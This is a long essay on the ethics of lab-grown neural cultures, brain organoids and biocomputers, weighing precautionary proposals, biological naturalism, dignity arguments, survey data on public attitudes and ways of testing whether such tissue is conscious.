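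- **Permissibility in principle.** The measure is compatible with human rights and with values that the public shares.
- **Adequacy.** It reduces the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible measure can.
- **Reasonable necessity.** It imposes no more cost or harm than that requires.
- **Consistency.** It fits the way society treats comparable risks, and does not create a new risk just as bad.

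A ban on all organoid research would fail the test of reasonable necessity, since it would also stop work on kidney organoids. Birch thinks two other responses could pass. Governments could ban only the type of organoid that is a sentience candidate, for a fixed time or indefinitely. Or they could license research on it under rules like those for animal experiments. In Britain, those rules require an ethics board to weigh harm against benefit and to ask whether something less likely to be sentient could be used instead. A company or laboratory that can't convene 150 people could still put the four questions to a small group that includes members of the public.

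Birch argues that tissue without pain receptors might still need protection, because in phantom pain the brain's pain mechanisms become active without any physical stimulus. An organoid might develop versions of those mechanisms, and its surroundings might then activate them unpredictably. In a biocomputer, the electrodes could activate them more directly, since they stimulate the tissue all day with pulses that nobody designed with pain pathways in mind.

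### Assuming that organoids are conscious

In 2022, the philosophers Niikawa, Hayashi, Shepherd and Sawai proposed assuming, as a precaution, that organoids are conscious, and then asking what kind of experience they could have. According to *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* (Cottier, 2023), they think the treatment an organoid is owed depends mainly on valence, meaning whether its experiences feel good or bad. An organoid with light-sensitive cells might dimly sense a flash and then darkness, without finding either pleasant or unpleasant. An organoid that models the limbic system, which is important for emotion, might feel something like a primitive emotion. One that models the networks behind self-reflection might be aware of itself.

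*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* (Kataoka, Lee and Sawai, 2024) uses the same approach to work out what the law should protect. It distinguishes experience without valence (neither good nor bad), experience with valence, and more developed cognition, in the order organoids might acquire them. If only good and bad experiences affect a being's welfare, an organoid that merely sensed light would have no welfare for the law to protect.

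Assuming that organoids are conscious lets researchers ask which brain regions a particular organoid models and avoid those linked to emotion, which is more useful than arguing about whether organoids are conscious. But the assumption removes less uncertainty than it seems to, because the evidence about whether an organoid's experiences would feel good or bad is at least as poor as the evidence about consciousness. Researchers also have to decide first which organoids the assumption covers. Anyone who assumes that a cortical organoid is conscious should explain why they don't assume the same of a kidney organoid.

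Milford and colleagues apply similar reasoning to DishBrain, using the free energy principle, which its makers favour. The neuroscientist Mark Solms, partly in work with Karl Friston, has extended that principle into a theory of consciousness in which rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. If Solms is right, and if a DishBrain culture were complex enough to be conscious, the random pulses after each miss would work by making it feel bad.

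Milford and colleagues then compare DishBrain with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. A system has to be conscious, have a model of itself, be capable of states with negative valence, and be unable to distance itself from them. They find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but also nothing incompatible with these conditions. They want strict limits on the number and type of neurons in such experiments, and on the experiments' purpose and duration, until there is some agreement about what consciousness is and how to measure it.

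Their argument challenges Cortical Labs, but less than it might appear. A scientist can use the free energy principle to explain learning without accepting Solms's theory of feeling. That theory also concerns departures from the conditions an organism needs to maintain itself, and a missed ball, as noted earlier, is not such a departure.

### Giving organoids the benefit of the doubt

Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, use human fetal development to decide when brain organoids need extra protection. Estimates of when a fetus becomes conscious vary, and they take 20 weeks as the earliest age that can't be ruled out. Until an organoid resembles a fetal brain of that age, they would apply only the ordinary rules for stem-cell research. After that, they argue, researchers should "err on the side of generosity" and treat it as having at least partial moral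 status.

This would not give an organoid a right to life. Koplin and Savulescu reserve absolute protections for persons, who have capacities such as rationality and sophisticated self-awareness, and they point out that society allows harmful experiments on mice. They would permit research on a possibly conscious organoid under six conditions:

- the purpose is important enough to outweigh the expected harm, including harm to the organoids
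- researchers could not use non-conscious material instead
- they use as few organoids as the question requires
- the organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the research needs
- the design keeps possible suffering to a minimum
- the work causes no severe, long-term suffering, unless something critically important depends on it

They also suggest giving anaesthetics, or editing genes so that an organoid has less capacity for pain. A laboratory studying how cells divide could perhaps do either. A biocomputer company probably couldn't use anaesthetics, because they would suppress the activity it sells.

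Koplin and Savulescu expect that organoids connected to robots or animals could develop more than bare consciousness, so they want researchers to screen for any advanced abilities the tissue might plausibly acquire. An organoid with such abilities might need a stimulating environment or even company. A self-aware organoid could have desires about the future, in which case killing it would harm it even if it felt no pain. Symons reports in *Brain organoid research needs ethical oversight* that they also think it may be right to "overestimate" moral status in uncertain cases.

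Birch and Browning reject the 20-week line. They argue that nobody knows when a fetus becomes sentient, and that some researchers would start being cautious at 12 weeks, when the first connections from the thalamus reach the layer below the cortex. They think signs of sentience found in organoids should help to settle the question about fetuses, rather than the reverse.

The line also gives unclear results for tissue that laboratories can already grow. Wood and colleagues report that the pattern of gene activity in some organoids matches that of a fetal brain up to 24 weeks after conception, or about 26 weeks of gestational age. These organoids are well past the line in gene activity but far short of it in anatomy. A flat culture doesn't resemble a fetal brain of any age, so the comparison can't be applied to it.

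### Why dismissal may be premature

Wood and colleagues make a more limited case. They argue that scientists have no good grounds for ruling out consciousness in organoids in the near future, but they do not recommend any particular safeguard. Their reasons, besides the points about genes and growth described earlier, are that there is no agreed account of what consciousness requires and that some of the networks associated with it are already forming in organoids.

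Some proponents of precaution also accuse the sceptics of inconsistency. Researchers justify their work by how faithfully organoids reproduce human brain development, yet some are certain that this development will stop short of consciousness. Heart organoids, by comparison, start beating once they are mature enough.

This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't show that consciousness is likely. A model can be faithful in some respects and useless in others, and researchers who study how neurons form don't need their organoids to have working connections between distant regions. A small patch of heart cells can beat, whereas consciousness may require the organisation of a whole brain. Wood and colleagues accept that even a mature organoid might be an "empty house", with the right networks but no experience. Their argument supports continued investigation more than restrictions,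 which would need positive evidence under the likelihood-threshold argument described earlier.

### An illustrative calculation

The expected harm from a practice is the probability that it causes suffering multiplied by the amount of suffering if it does. In the illustrative calculation below, every number is invented except the 120 units at Cortical Labs' Melbourne site.

Suppose that each unit stimulates its culture for 1,000 hours a year, which makes 120,000 hours in total. Let *p* be the probability that the cultures suffer during stimulation. The expected amount of suffering is then 120,000 × *p* hours a year. Suppose also that a protection, such as a limit on training time, costs the company $60,000 a year and halves the suffering. The cost of preventing one expected hour is

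$$\frac{\$60{,}000}{0.5 \times 120{,}000 \times p} = \frac{\$1}{p}$$

| Probability of suffering | Expected hours of suffering a year | Cost per expected hour prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12,000 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 120 | $1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.12 | $1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00012 | $1 billion |

The protection is well worth its price at the top of the table but nowhere near worth it at the bottom. If people would pay $100 to prevent an hour of suffering, the protection is worth buying when the probability of suffering is above 1 per cent. If an hour of a culture's suffering matters only a hundredth as much, because the experience would be faint, the protection isn't worth buying unless suffering is certain.

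Scale can also change the answer. If the $60,000 paid for a software change that any number of units could use, running it on 1,200 units would cut every figure in the last column to a tenth. The averages also don't show how the risk is distributed. Cultures of the same kind are so alike that probably all of them suffer or none do. If so, an expected 120 hours of suffering means a 1 in 1,000 chance of 120,000 hours and a 999 in 1,000 chance of none.

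Reasonable people's estimates of the probability could differ by a factor of a million, compared with a factor of ten for the cost of the protection, and no method exists for agreeing on a probability. Birch would therefore let a panel hear such calculations but not let the results determine the policy. Birch also disputes how a scale used by British officials puts probabilities into words. It reserves "realistic possibility" for chances of at least 40 per cent, which Birch considers far too high a bar, and describes a 5 per cent chance as "remote".

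### Whether precaution has a stopping point

The table also shows why critics fear that precaution has no limit. Even a tiny probability produces a large expected harm if there are enough cultures. The same arithmetic could be used to argue for protecting kidney organoids or bacteria.

Birch replies that expected harm is considered only after a system qualifies as a sentience candidate, and that most systems never do. Spinal cords, ordinary tissue samples, kidney organoids and single-celled organisms don't qualify because none of the five positions gives a reason to suspect they are sentient. Having many neurons isn't enough to qualify a system. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can have otherwise normal mental development.

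The full version of integrated information theory implies that even a kidney organoid has some form of experience. Birch excludes it as speculation without empirical support, though many of the theory's supporters would object. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai report that, on several theories, existing brain organoids could already be conscious. The case for precaution therefore has a stopping point, but where it lies depends on a judgement about which theories to take seriously, and Birch accepts that this judgement is partly based on values. The stopping point can reasonably move as evidence comes in, though this would leave a company planning a product with uncertainty.

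### The cost to patients and animals

Another objection is that precaution would slow research that helps patients and spares animals. The law professor Nita Farahany, quoted by Cottier, calls organoids "our best hope" of relieving a great deal of suffering from neurological and psychiatric disorders. Farahany proposes writing guidelines that protect organoids while the medical work continues.

Birch and Browning reply that people could raise the same objection to rules for animal research, where few find it persuasive. A licensing system lets valuable work go ahead but blocks the use of a possibly sentient organoid when something simpler would do. Birch adds that rules should not favour experiments on mice, which clearly can suffer, over experiments on organoids that only might. If an organoid could replace a more harmful animal experiment, governments should also consider banning that experiment.

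Badly designed precautions could still make things worse. Lavazza's *'Consciousnessoids'* (2021) suggests that researchers who suspect human organoids of being partly conscious might do better to use primate organoids, but concedes that those could suffer too. Replacing animals with organoids carries the same risk. Jonathan Birch warns in a Species Unite interview that growing a sentient organoid to replace an animal would replace "one sentient being with another" and might not improve anything.

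The system that Birch and Browning want to copy also has a mixed record. Researchers have worked for more than fifty years under the principle that they should replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and refine their methods to reduce suffering. Birch points out that the total number of animals used has risen drastically since then because the number of laboratories grew. A review board that approves experiments one at a time could likewise approve each new rack of biocomputers without anyone deciding how many racks there should be in total.

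The objection is much weaker against rules for commercial computing, where a delay costs no patient a treatment and no animal its life.

### From consciousness to protection

Even proof that a culture is conscious would not settle what it is owed. Kreitmair (2023) argues in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that consciousness doesn't come in degrees. A sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person, but is not more conscious. If this is right, a measure of consciousness can't show how much protection to give, although many people assume that a more conscious being has a higher moral status and deserves more protection.

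According to Kreitmair, the content of experience is what matters. If one being can experience only light or dark and another can have a thousand different experiences, both are conscious, but the death of the second would be the greater loss. Current theories of consciousness might indicate that an organoid is having experiences, but they are too coarse to show what those experiences are like. Kreitmair concludes that protections will have to rest on something else, probably a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate of being wrong about an organoid's moral status.

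A defender of precaution can accept most of this. Birch's citizens' panel exists to make that kind of judgement. Asking only about suffering also helps, because we can know that agony is bad without cataloguing a being's experiences. Kreitmair is less sure that valence deserves special treatment, and suggests that a bad feeling may matter less in a being with no sense that its experience continues through time. A culture that starts afresh every session might be such a being.

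The difficulty is greater for practical measures. Birch's definition of a sentience candidate requires enough evidence to identify risks to welfare, and a flat culture might not meet that requirement even if everyone agreed that it was conscious. For animals with altered brains, Birch and Browning suggest that researchers should treat their own ignorance of an animal's needs as a risk of unforeseen harm, and the same advice would suit biocomputers.

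Growing fewer cultures or using simpler tissue reduces the possible suffering even if researchers don't know what a culture feels. Changing the training signal is less reliable without that knowledge. An operator might drop the random "punishment" pulses and keep the regular "reward" bursts, but the bursts could be the part that hurts.

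## The case that living or human tissue matters in itself

Sceptics and advocates of precaution both judge a neural culture mainly by its organisation, such as whether it has a brainstem or has ever had a body. Others think the material matters too, because it is alive and often human. These are separate arguments, and only the argument from life covers a mouse neuron. People who stress life think consciousness may depend on being alive, while people who stress human origin think that origin matters even if the tissue never feels anything.

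### Why consciousness might require life

Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them are. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth builds the case in steps:

1. The brain perceives by predicting. It guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't match. What a person consciously perceives is the current best guess.
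2. The brain also predicts the condition of the body, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen. These predictions work as targets, and the brain acts to keep the body close to them. Emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how this regulation is going.
3. Prediction probably evolved to keep the body alive, so ordinary perception grew out of the same mechanism.
4. Regulation goes all the way down to single cells. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, a process called autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer doesn't rebuild its own chips.
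5. The free energy principle, the theory behind DishBrain's training signals, gives metabolism and perception the same mathematical form. They may therefore be one continuous process, with no point at which the living material stops mattering.

Seth concludes that nobody can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is made of. For example, the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons may fire partly to keep harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up. A silicon part that fired for the same reason would need a metabolism too. If cultured neurons behave this way, some of the spikes that a decoder counts as "move the paddle up" help protect the cells that fire them.

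The appeal to the free energy principle is the most contested step, and Seth acknowledges the dispute. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he also admits that biological naturalism has no conclusive argument behind it and remains a minority view.

### A test that any living cell passes

The philosopher Bradford Saad tries to state exactly which claim about biology would rule out conscious AI, though he doesn't defend biological naturalism. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) calls this claim the biological requirement. It holds that, under the laws of nature, anything that has an experience must have a biological state. This is weaker than the familiar claim that every experience is a brain state, because it allows that an experience might require biology plus something else, such as a body or a connection to the surroundings.

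Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Some versions require both this organisation and a broadcasting network made of neurons. If one of these versions is right, a language model could have the right organisation and still not be conscious, because it has no neurons. A flat culture of neurons would not be conscious either unless it had a workspace, which it almost certainly lacks.

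A neural culture meets the biological requirement, but so do yeast and skin cells. The requirement can therefore exclude silicon without giving any positive reason to suspect that a culture is conscious. Still, if the requirement is correct, a dish of neurons that barely plays Pong is a better candidate for consciousness than the most capable AI model, because the model cannot be conscious. Seth accepts something close to this, and worries more about consciousness emerging by accident in brain organoids than in any new language model.

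This ranking needs more confidence in biology than it might seem. Let *r* be the probability that the biological requirement is true, *s* the chance that a particular AI system is conscious if the requirement is false, and *c* the overall chance that a particular culture is conscious. The culture is the better candidate only if

$$c > (1-r)\,s$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 1 in 10. If *c* is 1 in 1,000, *r* has to be above 99 per cent, and if *c* is 1 in 100, *r* has to be above 90 per cent. Someone who thinks consciousness probably requires life could therefore still worry more about an advanced AI system than about a flat culture. Seth has separate reasons for doubting that computation produces experience, and these lower *s* and make the ranking easier to defend.

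### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. In their best-known argument, we imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour stays the same. If consciousness required living neurons, the person's experience would fade while they went on describing it as vivid. The philosopher David Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences.

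Seth replies that silicon probably couldn't copy a neuron so exactly. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals between neurons by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at too many places to be practical.

According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a long reply on a blog about digital minds, this objection does not refute Chalmers's own conclusion. Chalmers claims only that exact functional copies would share experiences, and takes no position on which materials could be used to make such a copy. If Chalmers is right, being alive would not make a neural culture a better candidate for consciousness than a perfect electronic copy of it. It wouldn't follow that any existing AI model is conscious, because none copies the organisation of a brain in that detail.

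Seth also argues that simulating something doesn't bring it into existence, since a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really adds. Neither example settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or like addition.

The blog post collects several replies to Seth from other critics, who ask what the special features of life have to do with experience. Leonard Dung points out that Seth's argument needs a feature that only living things have and a reason to think consciousness requires it. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that self-production is such a feature, because a robot could maintain itself and desktop computers arguably already do. Matthias Michel observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people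 keep breathing and digesting under general anaesthesia.

Michel's examples show that being alive is only weak evidence that a culture is conscious, since an unconscious patient's cells also maintain themselves. They don't refute Seth, who claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. Seth's simplest evidence is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all these beings also have brains that developed in bodies, so the pattern can't show which shared feature matters.

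### Whether a culture regulates itself

The neurons in a CL1 have no body and don't control the equipment that keeps them alive. Dependence on a machine can't be decisive by itself, because a patient on a ventilator may be fully awake. But that patient's brain still regulates much of a body.

Only part of Seth's argument applies to biocomputers that have no body. The steps that explain why experience feels good or bad concern a brain that predicts and controls the condition of a body. The steps about self-maintaining cells still apply to a culture without a body, but they apply equally to skin.

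Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) take a similar view of life in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, arguing that a living organism's existence depends on its own actions and that its survival involves processes within cells, between cells and across the whole organism. A culture fits this description within its cells and partly between them, as when astrocytes support neurons, but not as a whole. Seth also distinguishes goals that arise within an organism from goals that someone else imposes on it, and keeping a virtual ball in play is an imposed goal.

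On this evidence, current cultures are alive but do not regulate themselves as Seth's account of feeling requires. Seth leaves open the possibility that consciousness needs living tissue but not a body, and calls organoids an interesting test case. The worry that organoids could accidentally become conscious depends on that possibility, and the argument from bodily regulation does little to support it.

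### Concerns that don't depend on feeling

The ethicists Andrea Lavazza and Massimo Reichlin argue in *Human Brain Organoids* (2023) that growing and using human brain tissue can be troubling even if the tissue never feels anything. They compare this to gestating a fetus in an artificial womb for research. No child would result, but the practice might encourage people to treat the beginnings of human life as products. Using human neural tissue as a mere instrument could likewise weaken the values that protect embryos, fetuses and others whose moral status people dispute.

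This is a prediction about how attitudes would change, which Lavazza and Reichlin raise as a risk but do not measure. The history of cell culture gives some reason to doubt it. Laboratories have grown human cell lines since the 1950s, and many countries still adopted limits on embryo research in the decades that followed.

Seth describes a related danger, drawing on Kant: people who mistreat machines that seem to have feelings may become callous towards beings that really have them. A chatbot that begs its user to stop is a much better example than a biocomputer, because a culture in a closed box shows its user no distress.

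Lavazza and Reichlin are also concerned about the people who will use such devices. People grow attached to tools and pets, and may react strongly to a device that contains brain cells with the DNA of a particular living or dead person. They compare this unease to the disgust most people feel at eating human meat grown in a laboratory, even though nobody would die to produce it. They think society should drop taboos that lead to discrimination, as the one against interracial marriage did, but has no urgent reason to argue people out of harmless ones.

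They concede that there is no moral argument in itself against using lab-grown human cells to improve a device, and that appeals to dignity seem "easily overcome". A laboratory could, for example, edit the cells' DNA so that it matched nobody who had ever lived. They see users' moral sensitivity as the remaining concern, but expect it might fade with habit.

### Human cells, human potential and human dignity

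If human DNA were enough to give tissue moral status, every human cell line would have it. Lavazza and Reichlin themselves say that growing skin cells raises no moral concern. In the DishBrain study, Kagan and colleagues also ran Pong on human kidney cells as a control, but the protests were about the neurons.

Defenders of the argument from human origin can answer that brain tissue is special because people associate the brain with what makes them human. But people make that association because brains support thought and feeling. A piece of tissue's resemblance to a brain is therefore a reason to check whether it feels anything, but only a weak reason to protect it if it neither thinks nor feels.

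The view that all members of the human species have moral status does not automatically protect cultures of human tissue. It usually applies to human organisms, such as embryos and newborns, and a kidney is human without being a member of the species. Lavazza and Reichlin accept that an organoid resembles an organ and is not an organism, but they suggest that a sentient human organoid might have higher moral status than a mouse or a parrot. That would be hard to justify if the animal had richer experience, because the only reason to rank the organoid higher would be that its cells came from a human.

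The argument from potential is even weaker for this tissue. An embryo in a womb may develop into a person if nothing interferes, but a cortical organoid left to grow develops a larger dead core. Ideal nutrients might give it more neurons, but it would still lack the rest of a human body. It may have the potential to become sentient, which is a good reason to monitor it, but if researchers destroy it before then, it will not have had any experiences.

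People who accept these arguments may have a reason to favour organoid research. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that anyone who bases moral status on species membership or potential will probably oppose embryo research, and may therefore prefer carefully limited work on organoids. Someone who bases it on present capacities could prefer neural tissue from early embryos, because it is better organised than organoids and scientists are more confident that it isn't yet conscious.

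Dignity arguments often rely on Kant's principle that people must never treat a person merely as a means. Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss a version that allows researchers to use embryos left over from fertility treatment but not to create new ones for research. Creating neural cultures would always break a rule like this, since laboratories make them only for use. But Kant's principle protects persons, and on some views potential persons, so it can't by itself show that a culture is either.

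The clearest test of whether human origin matters is to replace human neurons with mouse neurons, since DishBrain worked with both. The replacement should make little moral difference if feeling is what matters and the neurons have the same number and organisation. If human origin is what matters, it removes the problem even though the device does the same work. Using mouse neurons might also make things worse if they came from embryos rather than stem cells, because animals would have to die for them.

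*The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* distinguishes biological from moral humanisation. An animal is biologically humanised if it contains human cells, and morally humanised if it gains a moral status like a person's, for instance through enhanced cognition. Many ethicists see nothing wrong with biological humanisation in itself. By the same reasoning, a chip containing human neurons is partly human in the biological sense, but its moral status depends on what those neurons can do.

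### Whether an organoid could be a legal person

In most countries a human being becomes a legal person at birth, and organoids are never born. Lavazza and Reichlin note that the law treats the brain as the key organ in determining whether someone has died. Rules about brain death establish when an existing person's life has ended, but they don't imply that growing a working piece of brain creates a new person.

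Legislatures can also grant legal personality to things that aren't human beings. Companies have it, and in 2017 New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River, with guardians to act on the river's behalf. A legislature could do the same for an organoid without deciding that it has a mind. An organoid could also be able to suffer but lack legal personality, like mice today.

Legal personality would be a clumsy way to protect a culture. It lets its holder own property, make contracts and sue, but a guardian using those rights for a culture would have little idea what the culture needed. A right to life would also achieve little for cells that work for six months at most. Animal-welfare law restricts what people may do to a mouse without making the mouse a legal person, and a similar law could cover a sentient organoid. A company might also use a biocomputer's legal personality to avoid paying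 for damage caused by the device.

### What the public and donors think

Lavazza and Reichlin's strongest argument depends on what ordinary people feel, which surveys can measure. Sawai, Koike and Kataoka (2026), in *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research*, report an online survey of 326 Japanese adults from December 2022. Between 94 and 97 per cent agreed with using organoids to understand the brain, investigate diseases and develop treatments or drugs. The same people had many worries:

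| Possible problem | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Unanticipated risks | 95% |
| Commercialisation | 84% |
| Cloning of the cell donor | 84% |
| Consciousness, such as feeling pain | 75% |
| Leaks of donors' personal information | 66% |
| Unnaturalness | 48% |
| Violation of human dignity | 48% |
| Desecration of life | 37% |
| Researchers "playing God" | 28% |

Concern about dignity was common, but much less common than concern about consciousness and commerce. The participants came from a crowdsourcing site, and people in their forties and university graduates were overrepresented. Sawai and colleagues asked how worried people were, but not how soon they expected each problem.

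Some of the worry rests on a mistake about how organoids relate to their donors. In a survey of 2,095 Americans that Sawai and colleagues cite, 38 per cent believed donors and organoids could share thoughts. Some Japanese respondents thought an organoid's mental features would mirror the donor's. An organoid can't do either, because it inherits the donor's genes but not the connections that the donor's brain formed over a lifetime. Better information won't necessarily reassure people, however. Japanese respondents who scored higher on a comprehension test were slightly more supportive of the research and also slightly more concerned about consciousness.

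People also disagree with many ethicists about which experiences matter. In the Japanese survey, 78 per cent were concerned that organoids might feel pain, while about a fifth were not. Sixty-eight per cent were concerned that organoids might merely see or hear. In a study of 357 English speakers, judgements about how people may treat an organoid depended partly on whether it could see, even apart from pain.

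There is less evidence about donors. Researchers interviewed 67 Americans about giving cells for brain organoids, and the interviewees emphasized informed consent, continued contact with the researchers and sound ethical oversight. Those interviews were about research, and someone who gives cells to help cure a disease may feel differently about a company renting out neurons grown from them.

None of these results measures attitudes to computing with human neurons. Sawai and colleagues didn't ask about it and recommend that future studies do. The near-unanimous support in their survey was for brain research and medicine, so a company can't cite it as approval for using neurons to detect fraud. The concern about commercialisation is more relevant but hard to interpret, since some people may object to any sale of brain tissue and others only to donors going unpaid.

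If users' unease is the main problem, labelling the devices would deal with much of it, because people who object could choose something else. That works for someone who buys a CL1, but if a bank uses a rented culture to screen payments, its customers won't know unless the bank tells them.

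## What could show that a culture is conscious or feels anything

Doctors sometimes have to judge whether a patient who can't speak or move is conscious. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* that organoids pose a similar problem. Researchers look for brain activity in these patients that a theory of consciousness links to experience, and they could do the same with neural tissue in a dish. But doctors know that the patient's brain once supported consciousness because the patient used to talk and act, and no culture has such a history.

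### What the main theories require

Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is above zero only if a system's parts affect one another in a way that can't be reduced to the effects of separate parts. Global workspace theory requires information to be broadcast to many specialised systems. According to recurrent processing theory, a sensation becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. Embodied theories require a body, though they differ on what counts as one.

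| Theory | Requirement | Flat culture | Cortical organoid | Multi-region assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Φ above zero, and higher than in any overlapping system | Probably, to an unknown degree | Probably, to an unknown degree | Probably within each region; across the whole only if signals run both ways |
| Global workspace | Specialised systems, and a network that broadcasts to all of them | No | No, since it models one region | Not shown: it has separate regions but no known broadcast |
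| Recurrent processing | Feedback from later to earlier stages of sensory processing | Loops between cells, but no stages | Loops, but no distinct sensory areas | Not shown, but possible with sensory tissue and return connections |
| Higher-order | Representation of one's own mental states | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Embodied | A history of sensing and acting; on stricter versions, a body to keep alive | Only in a closed loop, and only on the looser version | Only in a closed loop, and only on the looser version | Perhaps on the looser version, if it includes sensory or motor tissue |

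In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) applied the first four theories to DishBrain and found that only integrated information theory leaves room for consciousness in it. They also inferred from the culture's firing and its improvement at Pong that its Φ is high. That doesn't follow, because a thousand neurons with no connections between them can all fire quickly and still have a Φ of zero as a group. To calculate Φ, researchers must know how the system would behave from every state it could be in. Sixty elements that are each on or off have 2<sup>60</sup> possible states, or about a billion billion, so nobody can do this for a culture.

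A Φ above zero would also mean little by itself, since the theory allows minimal consciousness even in a single photodiode, as Owen and colleagues note.

The assembloid column is the least certain. Wood and colleagues argue that the coordinated activity spreading through multi-region organoids may be the beginning of a workspace. But a workspace has to deliver particular information to systems that use it, and synchrony alone doesn't show that this is happening. During a generalised epileptic seizure, much of the brain fires in synchrony and the person loses consciousness.

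It would also be hard to recognise a workspace in a dish. Owen and colleagues point out that scientists know what Broca's area does because it is active when people speak, whereas an isolated organoid does nothing that would reveal what its parts are for. In a biocomputer, the decoder labels one group of cells "move up", but a programmer chose that label, so it isn't evidence of what the cells are for.

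Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference thought current organoids unlikely to be conscious, partly because they lack connections between thalamus and cortex. This reason is weaker for assembloids that join tissue resembling these two regions, such as the one in *Recreating the human brain*. *Diencephalic organoids* reports that such models still lack inhibitory cells from the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin layer that regulates signals between thalamus and cortex. Their thalamic tissue also does not form separate nuclei, and their cortical tissue does not divide into areas.

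A "no" in the table is weak evidence too. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* points out that nearly all these theories draw on adults who can describe their experiences. Tissue that fails their requirements is unlike an adult human brain, but it might still have some simpler kind of experience that the theories don't describe.

Some philosophers would reject the whole approach. In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*, Matthew Owen, who has become more doubtful about organoid consciousness over time, describes a view on which consciousness belongs to a subject, such as a whole human being, who uses a brain to exercise it. If an organoid isn't a subject, it can't be conscious, whatever its activity looks like. The weakness of this view is that it gives no way to tell from a recording whether a subject is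 present, so no experiment on tissue could count for or against the view.

### Why neuron counts settle little

Published counts put cultures and organoids in the same range as insects.

| System | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 |
| Flat culture on a CL1 | 200,000 to 800,000 |
| Honeybee | 1 million |
| Larger organoids, according to the Asilomar report | 1 to 2 million |
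| Human | 86 billion |

A CL1 culture can have 800,000 neurons, more than five times as many as a fruit fly. The fly can find food, court a mate and learn to avoid a smell, while a culture with about 800,000 neurons barely improves at Pong. The fly can do more because evolution shaped its wiring and because it has a body.

Adding up neurons can also produce absurd results. At 800,000 neurons each, the 120 units in Melbourne would hold 96 million, more than a mouse brain. But neurons in different dishes are not connected, and few people would conclude that the building is as likely to be conscious as a mouse. Owen and colleagues say that under integrated information theory, the number of neurons matters less than whether they are connected in the right way.

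Being small doesn't rule out sentience either, as Birch's example of the bee showed. But having as many neurons as a bee doesn't make an organoid as likely to feel something, because it lacks the bee's organisation.

### Brain waves like those of premature babies

A 2019 finding by Trujillo and colleagues has caused the most concern. They found that a model of premature babies' brain waves could also estimate the age of organoids. According to *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy*, firing, bursts and synchrony in these organoids kept increasing over ten months, and more than in flat cultures. The organoids also developed nested oscillations, in which the timing of a slow rhythm controls the strength of a faster one. The researchers blocked chemical signals with drugs and showed that both excitatory and inhibitory neurons were involved in the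 rhythms.

*‘Consciousnessoids’* describes the software's age estimates as showing no significant differences between babies and organoids. This overstates the result, because estimating age is a different task from telling a baby and an organoid apart.

Research on babies suggests a simpler reason for the resemblance. A premature baby's cortex produces strong bursts of activity separated by quiet periods. *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability* (Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cortex is temporarily less responsive to touch after a burst. This fits the idea that networks of neurons that excite one another need time to recover after each burst. An organoid contains such networks, so it could produce a similar pattern without sharing much else with a baby.

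Small pieces of real cortex also become active at about this stage, and nobody takes this as evidence that they are conscious. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* describes slices of human fetal cortex in which researchers detected no spikes at 23 weeks. By 26 weeks, neurons in the deeper layers could fire and were receiving spontaneous signals from other cells.

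The choice of comparison also affects how alarming the activity seems. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, write that the slow, synchronised firing of flat cultures can resemble the brain waves of sleep. Observers could therefore liken this kind of activity to that of either a baby's brain or an unconscious adult's.

A later review, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* (2026), describes the rhythms as immature and simplified, and warns against equating them with the activity of developed circuits. In another review, published in *Brain Organoids*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) add that electrical results depend heavily on the procedure and are hard for other laboratories to reproduce. The oscillations are good evidence that organoids form working networks but weak evidence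 of experience, since all the theories above require more than rhythm.

### Measuring the complexity of a response

Researchers can disturb the tissue and measure how it responds, instead of recording its spontaneous activity. In people, they send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's response with electrodes on the scalp. According to *Integrated information theory* (2026), the response in deep sleep or under anaesthesia stays near the stimulated spot and looks much the same at every electrode. In conscious people, it spreads further and varies from place to place.

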